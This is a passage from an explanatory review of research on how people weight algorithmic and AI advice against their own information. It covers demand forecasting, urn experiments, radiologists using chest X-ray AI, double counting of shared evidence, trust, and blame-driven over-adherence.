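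Some of the problem may have been that participants didn't know which inputs the algorithm used, rather than a habit of averaging. A participant who doesn't know that the algorithm ignores B has little reason to depart further from its prediction when B is large. In a second study by the same researchers, just telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced prediction error by 25%, which suggests that many of those who weren't told had not worked this out. A later section covers this remedy and a third study that discouraged averaging altogether.

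The second study suggests that the weight people put on the algorithm isn't strictly constant. Among participants who received no help, it was about 0.37 when private information was worth little and about 0.28 when it was worth a lot. They adjusted in the right direction, but by only 0.09, while the two best weights in the calculation above differ by 0.85. Naive advice weighting is best understood as a strong tendency to adjust too little, which some people will show more than others.

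It is harder to say how far the result carries over to real work, because the task was abstract. B was a number with a fixed effect on demand. A shop manager who hears that a school canteen is closing has to judge both how many extra sales to expect and how reliable the source is. That should make case-by-case weighting harder. But the news about the canteen is also more memorable than B = 100, and managers who know their shop may realise at once that the forecast cannot have taken it into account. The abstract task lacks these cues, so it may exaggerate the bias.

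### Why people adjust too little

Research on how people learn from evidence gives a plausible reason for the pattern. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) assume that people usually know in which direction new information should move their beliefs, but are unsure how far. They predicted that people would overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, and they found this in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting markets and financial markets.

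The lunch box example from the previous section fits this account. The manager knows that a canteen closure means more sales, whoever reports it. But if the manager is unsure how much more, they may treat every tip as moderately informative, which gives the customer's remark too much influence and the head teacher's information too little. The final forecasts then resemble those under naive advice weighting.

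These studies did not test how people combine what they know with an algorithm's prediction, so they cannot show that the same mechanism produced the demand results. But they make it less likely that the demand results are a quirk of one online task, because professional traders and bettors have money at stake and plenty of practice.

### Why the weights are also low

Weights of 0.28 and 0.37 are close together, but they are also low, similar to the 30–35% that people typically give to another person's advice. Giving too little weight and giving every case the same weight are separate faults. The most detailed evidence about low weights comes from experiments with no algorithm.

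In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) asked people to guess how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. Participants knew that the number was between 4 and 16. To help them guess, they had two sets of random draws from the urn, each of one, five or nine balls. Sometimes the participant made both sets, and sometimes a partner made one. A ball is just as informative whoever draws it, so participants should have given their partner's draws the same weight as their own.

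The first experiment was conducted in person with 500 people in Chennai, India. When participants had to learn about their partner's draws by talking to the partner, their guesses responded 54% less to those draws than to their own. The partners shared the payment for one randomly chosen guess, so neither had a reason to mislead the other. An extra draw by the participant raised expected earnings by 3.31 rupees, while an extra draw by the partner raised them by only 0.57.

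To test whether the gap arose because people had explained their draws badly or had not listened, the researchers had an experimenter tell participants exactly what their partner had drawn, for example five balls of which three were red. The gap grew to about 86%, and participants nearly ignored the information. The gap narrowed to 46% when the partners had also talked.

Distrust does not explain the gap either. In a second experiment with 292 adults, participants sat beside their partner and watched the balls come out of the urn. They still gave the partner's draws 41% less weight than their own.

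A third experiment, run online with 4,489 people in Britain and the United States, found a smaller gap of 17%. Doubling the stakes did not reduce it, and neither did showing both sets of draws in identical animations. Most people were unaware of what they were doing. Among the 77% who said they had treated the two sets of draws the same, guesses still responded 15% less to their partner's draws than to their own.

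The effort of getting the information seems to be part of the cause. In most versions of the online experiment, participants clicked a button to make their own draws. When the draws appeared on the screen without a click, the gap fell to 4%, too small to distinguish from zero. A manager who has spoken to customers and phoned the school has put much more effort into the canteen news than into a forecast that arrives automatically every Monday. The manager may therefore give the forecast too little weight without realizing it.

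This mechanism could explain a substantial part of the low weights. If two sources should get equal weight, a 54% discount on one of them reduces its share from 0.5 to about 0.32, which is in the range that the demand study found. But the 17% discount from the online experiment reduces it only to about 0.45, and the demand task also ran online. Conlon and colleagues say their results may apply to groups such as medical experts who use AI tools, but the partners in their experiments were people. Their participants also knew that the two sets of draws were separate evidence, whereas an algorithm's forecast often repeats part of what the person already knows, in which case some discount is correct.

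Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found a different reason for low weights when they studied fact-checking with AI in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. People responded too little to the AI's predictions mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information, and to a lesser extent because they underestimated the AI. If this is the main cause, people need to learn how accurate they are themselves as well as how accurate the algorithm is.

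Neither explanation predicts that weights will stay the same from case to case. Someone could discount every forecast by half and still follow it much more closely for kettles than for water bottles. A low average weight also isn't necessarily a mistake. In the calculation with M = 900, the best constant weight was 0.24, so a person who could not tell the products apart would have predicted best overall by giving the algorithm even less weight than these participants did.

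### Later evidence

The closest thing to a replication is *Warnings and Endorsements*, which shares some authors with the original paper. It concerns AI predictions for outliers, which are cases whose features differ from those in the AI's training data. An AI can make large errors on outliers, so people should adjust its predictions more for outliers than for ordinary cases. In an online experiment, participants who faced both kinds of case made adjustments that were too similar. They were 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than participants who faced only one kind.

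Those percentages are not comparable to the 20% to 61% in the demand study, though they look much worse. One set measures the distance from the best possible prediction and the other measures prediction error, and a percentage can be large simply because the comparison group did very well. The result is still useful because the same pattern appeared when the researchers looked at people's adjustments instead of their weights. This suggests that asking people to adjust the algorithm's forecast, which avoids the problems of averaging, will not by itself get them to adjust by the right amount in each case. Since the two projects share researchers and a similar design, a replication by a separate team would be stronger evidence than their agreement.

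The evidence in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) is more mixed. In its experiment, 377 people in the United States each saw 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, they gave the probability that the person pictured was over 21, saw an AI recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of answers from before and after the recommendation.

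At first sight, these people treated cases differently. They barely changed their estimates when the AI confirmed a confident first answer, changed them somewhat when they had been unsure, and changed them most when the AI contradicted a confident first answer. Standard probability theory predicts a different pattern. If the recommendation is strong enough to triple the odds that the person is over 21, someone who began at 50% should rise by 25 percentage points, to 75%, but someone who began at 5% should rise by only about 9 points, to 14%.

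A fixed rule nevertheless describes the behaviour well. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid set out its theory in *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025). A person first finds the belief closest to their own that agrees with the recommendation, then moves a constant share of the way towards it. Suppose that someone takes "More likely Over 21" to mean a probability of at least 50%, and always moves a quarter of the way. The weight is the same in every case, but they rise by about 11 points from 5%, by 2.5 points from 40%, and not at all from 70%.

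This rule has only one number to estimate, which is how far people move as a share of the full distance. It predicted average beliefs better than a model based on probability theory with three numbers to estimate. This was true both for participants who knew nothing about the AI and for those the researchers had told about its training and accuracy. For individual participants, a more flexible version that let each person have their own idea of what the recommendation implied worked better. The rule predicts that people stop moving once a recommendation agrees with them, but fewer than half of the participants clearly did.

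This is encouraging but indirect evidence for naive advice weighting, because Kovach and colleagues did not give participants private information whose value varied from one photograph to the next. A first answer of 5% might mean that a participant had noticed a revealing detail, or just that they were overconfident. If such answers mostly reflected overconfidence, participants were right to change them a lot when the AI's prediction differed from theirs.

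A further experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), tested whether richer advice helps people choose when to follow an AI. Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice. Others also saw explanations, separate advice for each type of data the AI had used, or both. People relied on the AI appropriately, by accepting correct advice or overriding wrong advice, in 61.8% of cases with the overall advice alone and 66.9% with both additions.

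The improvement came from following the AI more often, which helped only because the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants did not get better at telling good advice from bad. Anyone who always followed the AI would have scored 75%, more than any of the four groups did. Harmful overrides were more than twice as common as helpful ones. Overriding this AI at random would produce about three harmful overrides for every helpful one, so participants seem to have chosen their overrides only slightly better than chance. Because participants chose between accepting and rejecting the advice, the experiment didn't measure how much weight they gave it.

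### Finding the pattern in records

To check whether a manager gives every case the same weight, a supervisor should first sort the cases by the value of the manager's private information. Before the week's results come in, the manager can note whether they know something about a product that the forecast leaves out, and how they know it. Sorting by the size of the override would not work, because the size does not show how much the manager knew.

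If the manager also records a first prediction before seeing the forecast, the supervisor can estimate two weights for each group of products. The actual weight shows how far the manager moved toward the forecast. To estimate it, the supervisor plots the change from first to final prediction against the gap between the first prediction and the forecast, and takes the slope of the best-fitting line. The slope is more reliable than an average of separate weights, which can vary widely when the first prediction is close to the forecast. The warranted weight shows how far the manager should have moved, and the supervisor estimates it the same way, using actual sales in place of the final predictions.

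With the earlier figures of M = 900 and a manager who always moves a third of the way, the results would look like this:

| Products | Actual weight | Warranted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Manager knows nothing important beyond the forecast | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Manager has valuable private information | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Equal actual weights indicate a problem only if the warranted weights differ. If both warranted weights were 0.33, the manager would be averaging as well as possible.

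Most shops do not record first predictions, but a supervisor can detect the two opposite errors from the forecast, the final prediction and the sales. The supervisor compares each override with the difference between sales and the forecast. For the manager in the table, every 10 units of override on products with valuable private information would correspond to a difference of about 13 units in the same direction, so those overrides are too small. On the other products, every 10 units of override would correspond to a difference of only about 0.15 units, so the manager should have left those forecasts almost untouched. This comparison shows which overrides should be larger and which should be smaller, but it cannot prove that a constant weight is the cause.

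The supervisor should do these calculations for each manager separately. If one manager always copies the forecast and another always ignores it, their pooled records may look like those of two managers who each give the forecast half the weight. Valuable private information may also be rare, so it can take many months to collect enough cases to estimate a slope.

Sales records can hide over-adherence as well. Suppose the manager raises the water bottle forecast from 100 to 140 and orders 140 bottles, but customers would have bought 180. The shop sells out and records 140 sales, so the override looks exactly right. The supervisor needs to leave out weeks when a product sold out, or estimate how many more the shop would have sold.

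## Checking whether shared evidence is counted twice

People can also give an algorithm the wrong weight because they mistake its prediction for new evidence. In the earlier rare-disease example, a doctor and an algorithm each put the probability of disease at 40%, and the right answer was 80% because each had evidence that the other lacked. Now suppose that both estimates are based only on the same faint shadow on the patient's X-ray. The right answer is then still 40%, but a doctor who treats the algorithm's prediction as separate evidence will arrive at 80%.

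*Double counting* is the mistake of treating an algorithm's prediction as independent evidence when it rests partly on evidence the person has already used. Economists also call it correlation neglect or signal dependence neglect.

The doctor cannot determine from the two predictions alone how much to adjust their own, because the predictions are the same whether the evidence is shared or separate. The doctor also needs to know what evidence the algorithm used.

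Double counting leads the doctor in the X-ray example to follow the algorithm too closely, but it can also cause unwarranted overrides. Suppose the shop manager adds 40 to the lunch box forecast because the school term is about to start. The forecast already allows for the time of year, so the start of term is public information and the manager has counted it twice.

### A model of shared evidence

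Amin and colleagues built a model to find out when double counting cancels the benefit of advice. In the model, a person estimates an unknown number, such as the severity of a patient's illness. The evidence consists of many *cues*, each equal to the true number plus random noise. The person and the algorithm each have some of the cues, and they may have some in common. Each averages the cues it has.

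*Information overlap* is the share of the algorithm's cues that the person already has. If the algorithm uses 30 cues and the doctor has 20 of them, the overlap is 20/30, or 0.67.

Overlap does not measure private information. A doctor with 200 cues, including all 20 of the algorithm's, has an overlap of 1 but also a lot of private information, so she should ignore the algorithm. If she instead has only 20 cues, all among the algorithm's 200, the overlap is just 0.1, but she has no private information and should copy the algorithm.

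The model measures the quality of evidence by its *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of its noise. More cues mean higher precision. Let p be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand (such as how severe the illness usually is), h the precision of the person's evidence, a the precision of the algorithm's evidence and λ the overlap. For someone who uses independent sources correctly, the precisions add up, and the expected squared error is one divided by the total:

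error of the person alone = 1 / (p + h)

error of the algorithm alone = 1 / (p + a)

Now suppose the person sees the algorithm's prediction and double counts. They know how precise each source is but believe that the algorithm's cues are all new to them. Writing T for p + h + a, their error is:

error of the person with advice = 1 / T + 2λa / T²

The first term is the error the person would have if all the algorithm's cues were new to them. The second is the extra error from overlap, which arises partly because the algorithm adds less new evidence than it seems to and partly because the person gives the shared cues too much weight.

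Setting this error below the error of the person alone and simplifying gives the point at which advice starts to help:

a > (p + h) × (2λ − 1)

If the overlap is below one half, the right-hand side is negative, so even a very weak algorithm helps. If the overlap is above one half, a weak algorithm makes the person worse, because it repeats more than it adds. The algorithm does better alone than the person does with its advice when:

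2λa × (p + a) > h × (p + h + a)

Suppose that p and h are both 1 and the overlap is 0.67. Advice then harms the person if the algorithm's precision is below 2 × 0.34, or 0.68. Between 0.68 and about 1.10, the person with advice does better than either the person or the algorithm alone, which is called *complementarity*. Above 1.10, the algorithm alone does best. The table also shows the error of an ideal user, who knows how much the evidence overlaps and corrects for it.

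| Algorithm's precision | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Person who double counts | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.511 | 0.491 |
| 0.68 | 0.500 | 0.595 | 0.500 | 0.475 |
| 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.10 | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.447 |
| 1.30 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

In this example, advice from a weak algorithm raises the error by at most about 2%. The benefit lost to double counting is larger. With an algorithm of precision 0.90, an ideal user would reduce the error by 0.038, while a person who double counts reduces it by less than a third of that amount.

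The ideal user never does worse than the person alone or the algorithm alone, so in this model any failure to benefit from advice comes from how people use it. In the bottom row, for example, the person still has private information, so an ideal user could improve slightly on an algorithm of precision 1.30, but someone who double counts makes its predictions worse.

The range in which the person and the algorithm work best together shrinks as overlap rises. When p and h both equal 1, this range disappears once overlap reaches 0.75. Beyond that point, the better of the two should work alone.

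Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as an algorithm improves. If a diagnostic algorithm learns from more of the same kind of records, the share of its information that doctors already have will stay roughly the same. They conclude that the algorithm alone must eventually outperform people who use it. But that conclusion assumes that people keep ignoring the overlap however long they work with the algorithm, and that the algorithm picks up cues at random. Developers could instead look for data that doctors lack, which would reduce the overlap.

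### An experiment with radiologists

Radiology is a good place to look for double counting because radiologists and algorithms often examine the same image. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind, in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. For each patient, they gave the probability of various conditions and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

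The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which gave four conditions. The AI had learned from 224,316 X-rays and used only the image, and the researchers told participants so. The clinical history, which contained vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes, was therefore the radiologists' private information, while the X-ray was evidence they shared with the AI.

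A patient's history can help explain an ambiguous image. A cloudy patch on a lung might be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is more likely. Without a cough, the patch is more likely to be blood, which makes cancer a greater concern.

Most participants saw each patient only once. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget their earlier answers. A further 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. These repeated readings let the researchers see how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of the same patient.

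The main results concern two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. Given one patient with such a finding and one without, the AI gave the patient with the finding the higher probability 85% of the time. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Combining its prediction with a radiologist's in a statistical formula raised the 85% to 88%.

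Clinical history moved the radiologists' probabilities about 4% closer to the correct answers. The AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average, although the radiologists did pay attention to the AI. Seeing its predictions reduced the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's by about 18% and slowed the radiologists down by about 4%.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a patient did not have a condition, but less accurate when the AI was unsure. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure themselves, but made those who had been confident that the condition was absent less accurate. Someone who used the predictions correctly would not do worse on average in any of these groups, since they could ignore a prediction that added no information.

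### Who decides what is correct

Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists at another hospital. The specialists assessed every patient, and the researchers counted a condition as present if the panel's average probability for it was above 50%. They used a panel because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients who already look ill.

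This choice affects how the AI compares with the radiologists. When Agarwal and colleagues instead judged each radiologist against the average opinion of the other participants, the AI fell from the 78th percentile to the 43rd or 48th, depending on whether those participants had seen the clinical history. Radiologists may agree with one another partly because they share the same habits and mistakes, which would make this standard unfair to the AI. But given the drop, it is still unclear whether the AI was better than most of them.

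The benefit of clinical history also depends on the standard. The specialists on the panel had seen the history, so a radiologist who saw it too had a better chance of agreeing with them. When the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray, clinical history no longer helped. This is unsurprising, because using the history cannot improve agreement with a standard that leaves it out. More worryingly, the benefit was also too small to distinguish from zero when the researchers kept the panel but dropped the patients it was unsure about.

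The disappointing result for AI advice is more secure. Across six alternative analyses, the effect of the AI ranged from a slight improvement to a moderate worsening. In all six, radiologists gained far less than they would have by using the predictions better.

### Automation neglect and double counting

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how they changed their minds. It uses the logarithm of the odds because independent pieces of evidence then simply add up:

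log of final odds = b × algorithm's evidence + d × log of odds before seeing the algorithm

An ideal user has b and d both equal to 1, and counts as the algorithm's evidence only what it adds to their own. People can depart from this ideal in two ways:

- *Automation neglect* means giving the algorithm's information too little weight relative to one's own, so that b is smaller than d. The opposite, with b larger than d, is automation bias.
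- Double counting means getting the algorithm's evidence itself wrong, by working out what the prediction would mean to someone who had not yet seen the X-ray.

The researchers compared versions of the model with and without double counting, using 11,420 assessments for which they had the same radiologist's opinion with and without the AI. The version with double counting fitted far better. In that version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists also showed automation neglect.

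Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a condition at 10%, and the AI's prediction would multiply the odds by ten for someone who had seen nothing else. With these estimates, the radiologist ends at about 21%. If the AI had found something entirely new, the right answer would be about 53%, so the radiologist has moved much too little. The right answer would still be 10% if the AI had only detected the same shadow the radiologist had already seen, in which case the radiologist has moved too far. The radiologist responds the same way in both cases because a person who double counts does not consider whether the AI's evidence is new. This resembles naive advice weighting, except that the person neglects differences in how much the algorithm adds rather than in how much the person knows.

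The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. People often state probabilities that are too high or too low, and the main estimates do not correct for this. When the researchers adjusted the radiologists' probabilities to match how often the panel found a condition, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. The two weights were then almost equal, so there was little sign that radiologists favoured their own information over the AI's. They still seemed to react too weakly to both. The version with double counting again fitted best of the three the researchers compared, although all three fitted less well than before.

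The results are also uncertain because nobody can directly observe what a radiologist noticed in an X-ray. The researchers inferred it from the probabilities the radiologist gave for a range of conditions. If a radiologist noticed something that affected none of those probabilities, but that the AI also used, the model's estimate of how much of the AI's evidence was new to the radiologist would be wrong.

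### Why only one of these errors makes advice harmful

Suppose a radiologist gives their own evidence full weight and correctly works out what the AI adds, but then moves their probability only a quarter of the way to the best estimate. This may leave a wrong decision unchanged, but it can't turn a right one into a wrong one. For example, if treatment makes sense above 50% and the radiologist moves from 40% to 55%, the best estimate must be above 55%, so treating is the right decision. Agarwal and colleagues prove that advice never makes such a person's decisions worse in expectation.

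Someone with automation bias lacks this protection. They overreact to the AI, so they could move their estimate from 40% to 55% when the best answer was 45%, and treat a patient they should have left alone. But the radiologists in this experiment did not show automation bias on average.

Double counting can also make people overshoot the best answer, or even move in the wrong direction. Suppose that 15% of patients have a condition and an AI predicts a 30% chance that one of them has it. Someone who knows nothing else about the patient should become more worried. But suppose a radiologist has already studied the X-ray and put the probability at 50%, and the AI usually predicts about 60% for X-rays that look this bad to a radiologist. The 30% prediction is then surprisingly low, so the radiologist should become less worried. A radiologist who double counts compares the 30% with the 15% instead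 and becomes more worried.

Agarwal and colleagues used their model to sort the assessments by how double counting should affect them, then compared these predictions with what happened. The errors in the table are the distances between the radiologists' probabilities and the panel's verdict, which is 0 or 1.

| What double counting does | Share of assessments | Change in average error with the AI |
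|---|---|---|
| Right direction, without going too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The AI reduced errors in the group where double counting should do no harm and increased them in the other two. The three changes almost exactly cancel when weighted by each group's share, which explains how the AI could affect so many assessments while barely changing the average error. A model with automation neglect alone predicts an improvement in all three groups.

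The proof that automation neglect is harmless applies only when people keep giving their own evidence full weight. The estimate of d was 0.88, slightly less than full weight, so advice can sometimes lead to a worse decision even without double counting. But automation neglect alone could not reproduce the pattern in the table, so this is unlikely to be the main reason for the harm.

### How distrust can limit the damage

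Counting shared evidence twice and trusting the algorithm too little are errors that partly offset each other, because someone who distrusts the algorithm gives the shared evidence less weight the second time. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, added trust to a version of the cue model where people choose between two answers that are equally likely beforehand. They define *trust* as a number that multiplies the algorithm's evidence. It is 1 for someone who takes that evidence at full strength and lower for someone who discounts it.

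For a person who ignores overlap completely, a weak algorithm can do harm on average only if:

overlap > 1 − trust / 2

With full trust, the limit is 0.5, as in the original model. With trust of 0.5, it rises to 0.75, so advice no longer does harm at an overlap of 0.67. If we treat the radiologists' b of 0.26 as their level of trust, the limit is about 0.87.

People who discount a good algorithm's evidence gain less from it, so the algorithm overtakes the assisted person with weaker evidence than it would otherwise need. With an overlap of 0.5, the algorithm's evidence must be 1.62 times as strong as the person's if trust is 1, but only 1.41 times as strong if trust is 0.5. Persuading people to trust an algorithm more can therefore help or harm them, depending on how strong the algorithm is and how much of its evidence they already have.

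Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They first answered alone, then saw a response from an AI, either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. The analysis covered 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82% after they saw the AI's response.

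Despite this large gain, the workers gave the AI only about 28% of the weight that is optimal under the model. That is very close to the estimate for radiologists, although the tasks and people differed greatly. With GPT-4o, workers reached 85.1%, but the AI alone reached 88.4%. With Llama-3.1-8b, assisted workers and the AI alone did about equally well.

Part of this apparent distrust may be reasonable. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by asking it each question up to 50 times and counting how often it was right. The workers saw only one response, so they could not know which questions the AI nearly always got right and which it often got wrong. They therefore had reason to be more cautious than someone with the researchers' figures.

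A simulated rule that used the researchers' figures to decide when to follow the AI would have raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama-3.1-8b. Kong and colleagues suggest that workers could judge the reasoning in the weaker model's answers, which the rule could not do.

The workers and the AI shared little evidence that could be counted twice. The estimated overlap was 0.07 with GPT-4o and 0.13 with Llama-3.1-8b. It was highest in mathematics, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The researchers could rule out that workers ignored the overlap completely, but they could not tell how well workers accounted for it. In the radiology experiment, by contrast, the assumption that radiologists ignored the overlap completely fit the data best. Both results may be right, because radiologists and an AI that read the same image probably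 share much more evidence than a worker and a chatbot answering a physics question.

### When advice pushes out private information

So far, the person's own evidence has stayed the same whether or not they saw the algorithm's prediction. But the prediction may also change what people look at. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a 2026 working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports that radiologists used a patient's clinical history less when they could see an AI's prediction.

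Without the AI, history improved the radiologists' assessments most for the patients where it was most informative. With the AI, this pattern reversed, and radiologists who also had the history moved further from the best-informed assessment for those same patients.

It is sensible for radiologists to use the history somewhat less when they have the AI's prediction, because the AI makes the reading of the image more precise and leaves less uncertainty for the history to resolve. Similarly, the shop manager should make smaller adjustments for customers' remarks after the shop buys a better forecasting program. The researchers calculated the size of this sensible reduction and found that the actual reduction was about 2.6 times as large. For example, if an ideal radiologist would have drawn 10% less value from the history after seeing the AI's prediction, these radiologists would have drawn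 about 26% less.

The loss occurred in both clear and ambiguous cases, and in every group of radiologists except the most skilled. The radiologists did not seem to be making less effort, since they remained active on the screen, but they engaged less with the history and their answers stayed closer to the AI's. This is over-adherence, and it occurred even though the radiologists had the private information in front of them, because the AI's prediction drew their attention away from it.

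The INSEAD paper is probably a new analysis of the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Its abstract does not identify the data, but it describes the same kinds of participants and images, and the same variation in access to AI predictions and clinical history. The data are also available to other researchers under the name Collab-CXR. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), for example, uses them to test another way of assigning cases. These similarities do not prove that the INSEAD paper uses the same data, but it would be unwise to count its result as independent confirmation that AI advice causes problems for radiologists.

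If the data are the same, the result needs to be reconciled with that of Agarwal and colleagues, who detected no average difference in the benefit of clinical history between radiologists who saw the AI's predictions and those who did not. Both findings can be true if the AI reduced the benefit for patients whose history mattered most and increased it for others. But results for selected groups of patients are more likely to be due to chance than an overall average.

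Any measure of how informative a patient's history was contains some luck. If the researchers calculated it from the same assessments they used to show the benefit without the AI, that benefit would look too large for the patients whose histories ranked as most informative, and part of the drop with the AI would not be real. Such luck could make a real benefit look smaller, but would not by itself make it look like harm. A new experiment that identified the patients with informative histories in advance would settle the matter.

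The INSEAD result also complicates the idea of automation neglect. Radiologists may give too little weight to what the AI adds and too little attention to what only they know. The estimate of 0.88 for d also suggests that radiologists relied slightly less on their own evidence once they saw the AI's prediction. Telling them to rely more on the AI would address only the first problem and might make the second one worse.

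### Which cases to give to the person, the algorithm or both

Radiologists don't use the AI's predictions correctly, so there may be reason to hide the predictions from them in some cases. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked whether a hospital could do better by using the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist who sees the prediction, or a radiologist who doesn't.

The best choice depends on how serious a missed diagnosis is compared with the cost of a radiologist's time, which the researchers put at $10 per patient. They estimated from the radiologists' own decisions that a false alarm was typically about half as bad as a missed diagnosis. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the results were:

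- If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case.
- If it costs far more, radiologists should handle about 51% of cases, and in most of these they should not see the AI's prediction.
- If radiologists could use the predictions correctly, they should work with the AI in many more cases. Even if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI would decide only 21% of cases alone, to save the radiologists' time.

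The most accurate assignment of cases would reduce diagnostic errors and save about $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient, compared with giving every case to an unassisted radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist who uses the AI.

The earlier results imply that showing radiologists the AI's prediction is rarely the best choice. When the AI is confident, seeing its prediction makes radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone is more accurate still. When the AI is unsure, radiologists are more accurate than the AI, but seeing its prediction makes them less accurate.

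The recommendation is harder to apply than it sounds because it deals with one condition at a time, while a radiologist normally checks an X-ray for every condition at once. Letting the AI decide about one condition saves little time if a radiologist still has to read the image for the rest. Radiologists might also behave differently if they knew they received only cases that were difficult for the AI.

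A more basic limit is that the hospital would assign cases using only the AI's prediction. The prediction shows how uncertain the AI is about the image, but not whether the patient's history contains important information. If a patient's symptoms point strongly to a problem but the AI predicts with high confidence that the X-ray is normal, the hospital would assign the case to the AI, and nobody with the private information would look at it.

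### Looking for double counting in records

A supervisor can look for double counting without estimating a full model. For each case, the supervisor needs the person's first probability, the algorithm's probability, the person's final probability and the eventual outcome. The most informative cases are those where the person and the algorithm both gave a higher probability than usual.

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and the supervisor collects 200 cases in which a doctor and an algorithm each gave a probability of about 40%. After seeing the algorithm's prediction, the doctors raised theirs to 60% on average. If about 80 of the 200 patients turned out to have the disease, the algorithm had added almost no new information, and the doctors had let agreement make them too confident. If about 160 had it, the evidence was mostly separate, and the doctors should have raised their predictions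 further.

General overconfidence could produce the first pattern too. The supervisor should therefore check how many of the patients to whom doctors first gave a 40% chance of disease actually had it. If about 40% did, the doctors' first opinions were sound and the error began when they saw the algorithm's prediction.

Another check is to compare cases where the algorithm used only data the doctor had already examined with cases where it also used something new, such as a blood test the doctor had not seen. Doctors who allow for overlap will respond less to the algorithm in the first kind of case. If doctors respond equally to equally strong predictions in both, they are probably counting shared evidence twice. Kong and colleagues made a similar comparison using workers paired with two AI models whose evidence overlapped with the workers' own to different degrees.

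Both checks need reliable outcomes, which medicine often lacks. If the only available outcome is the opinion of other doctors who looked at the same X-ray, they may have misread the same shadow, and an overconfident diagnosis will then look correct. Checking is easier for a shop because next week's sales do not depend on anyone's opinion of the forecast, as long as the product stays in stock.

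## Checking whether blame or reputation drives the choice

The errors covered so far arise when people misjudge how much they know or how much the algorithm adds. But people who judge both correctly can still make the wrong decision because they care how it will look. A doctor may order a test they think unnecessary because an algorithm recommended it and skipping it would be hard to defend if the patient turned out to be ill. A forecaster may depart from a good algorithm because always agreeing with it would make them look replaceable. Teaching either of them more about the algorithm would not solve the problem.

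### When going against the algorithm makes errors more costly

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who chooses between a safe and a risky action after an algorithm recommends one of them. They assume that an error leaves this person worse off if they went against the recommendation, although the harm to the patient or the public is the same.

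Suppose an unnecessary test costs 1 and a missed disease costs 9. A doctor who cares only about these costs should skip the test when the probability of disease is below:

cost of unnecessary test / (cost of unnecessary test + cost of missed disease) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%

Now suppose the algorithm recommends the test, and the doctor expects a further personal loss of 10, from complaints and inquiries, if they reject this advice and miss the disease. The doctor will then skip the test only if the probability of disease is below 1 / (1 + 9 + 10), or 5%.

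One patient developed chest pain after moving a wardrobe, a fact that is not in the algorithm's data. The doctor considers this and the algorithm's advice, and correctly puts the probability of disease at 8%.

| Expected cost | Skip the test | Order the test |
|---|---|---|
| Without blame | 0.08 × 9 = 0.72 | 0.92 × 1 = 0.92 |
| With blame | 0.08 × 19 = 1.52 | 0.92 × 1 = 0.92 |

Skipping the test is the better decision, but the doctor orders it. This is over-adherence without any misjudgement.

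Blame changes the decision only for patients whose risk is between 5% and 10%. At 1% the doctor would skip the test anyway, and at 20% the test is justified. Fear of blame therefore mostly stops the doctor from acting on private information that is useful but not conclusive. The doctor would still override the algorithm for something as clear as a broken leg.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the blame for rejecting a recommendation grows, people follow recommendations more, and their decisions get worse or at best stay equally good. A recommendation can even be worse than none, for example if it contains almost no information but anyone who rejects it still risks blame. These results assume that the doctor combines all the evidence correctly and, apart from the blame, wants what the hospital wants.

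People are often blamed more for one kind of error than for the other. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that doctors rarely face lawsuits for ordering an unnecessary test. If a judge jails a harmless defendant, nobody sees how that person would have behaved if released. Fear of blame should therefore mainly discourage people from overriding cautious advice.

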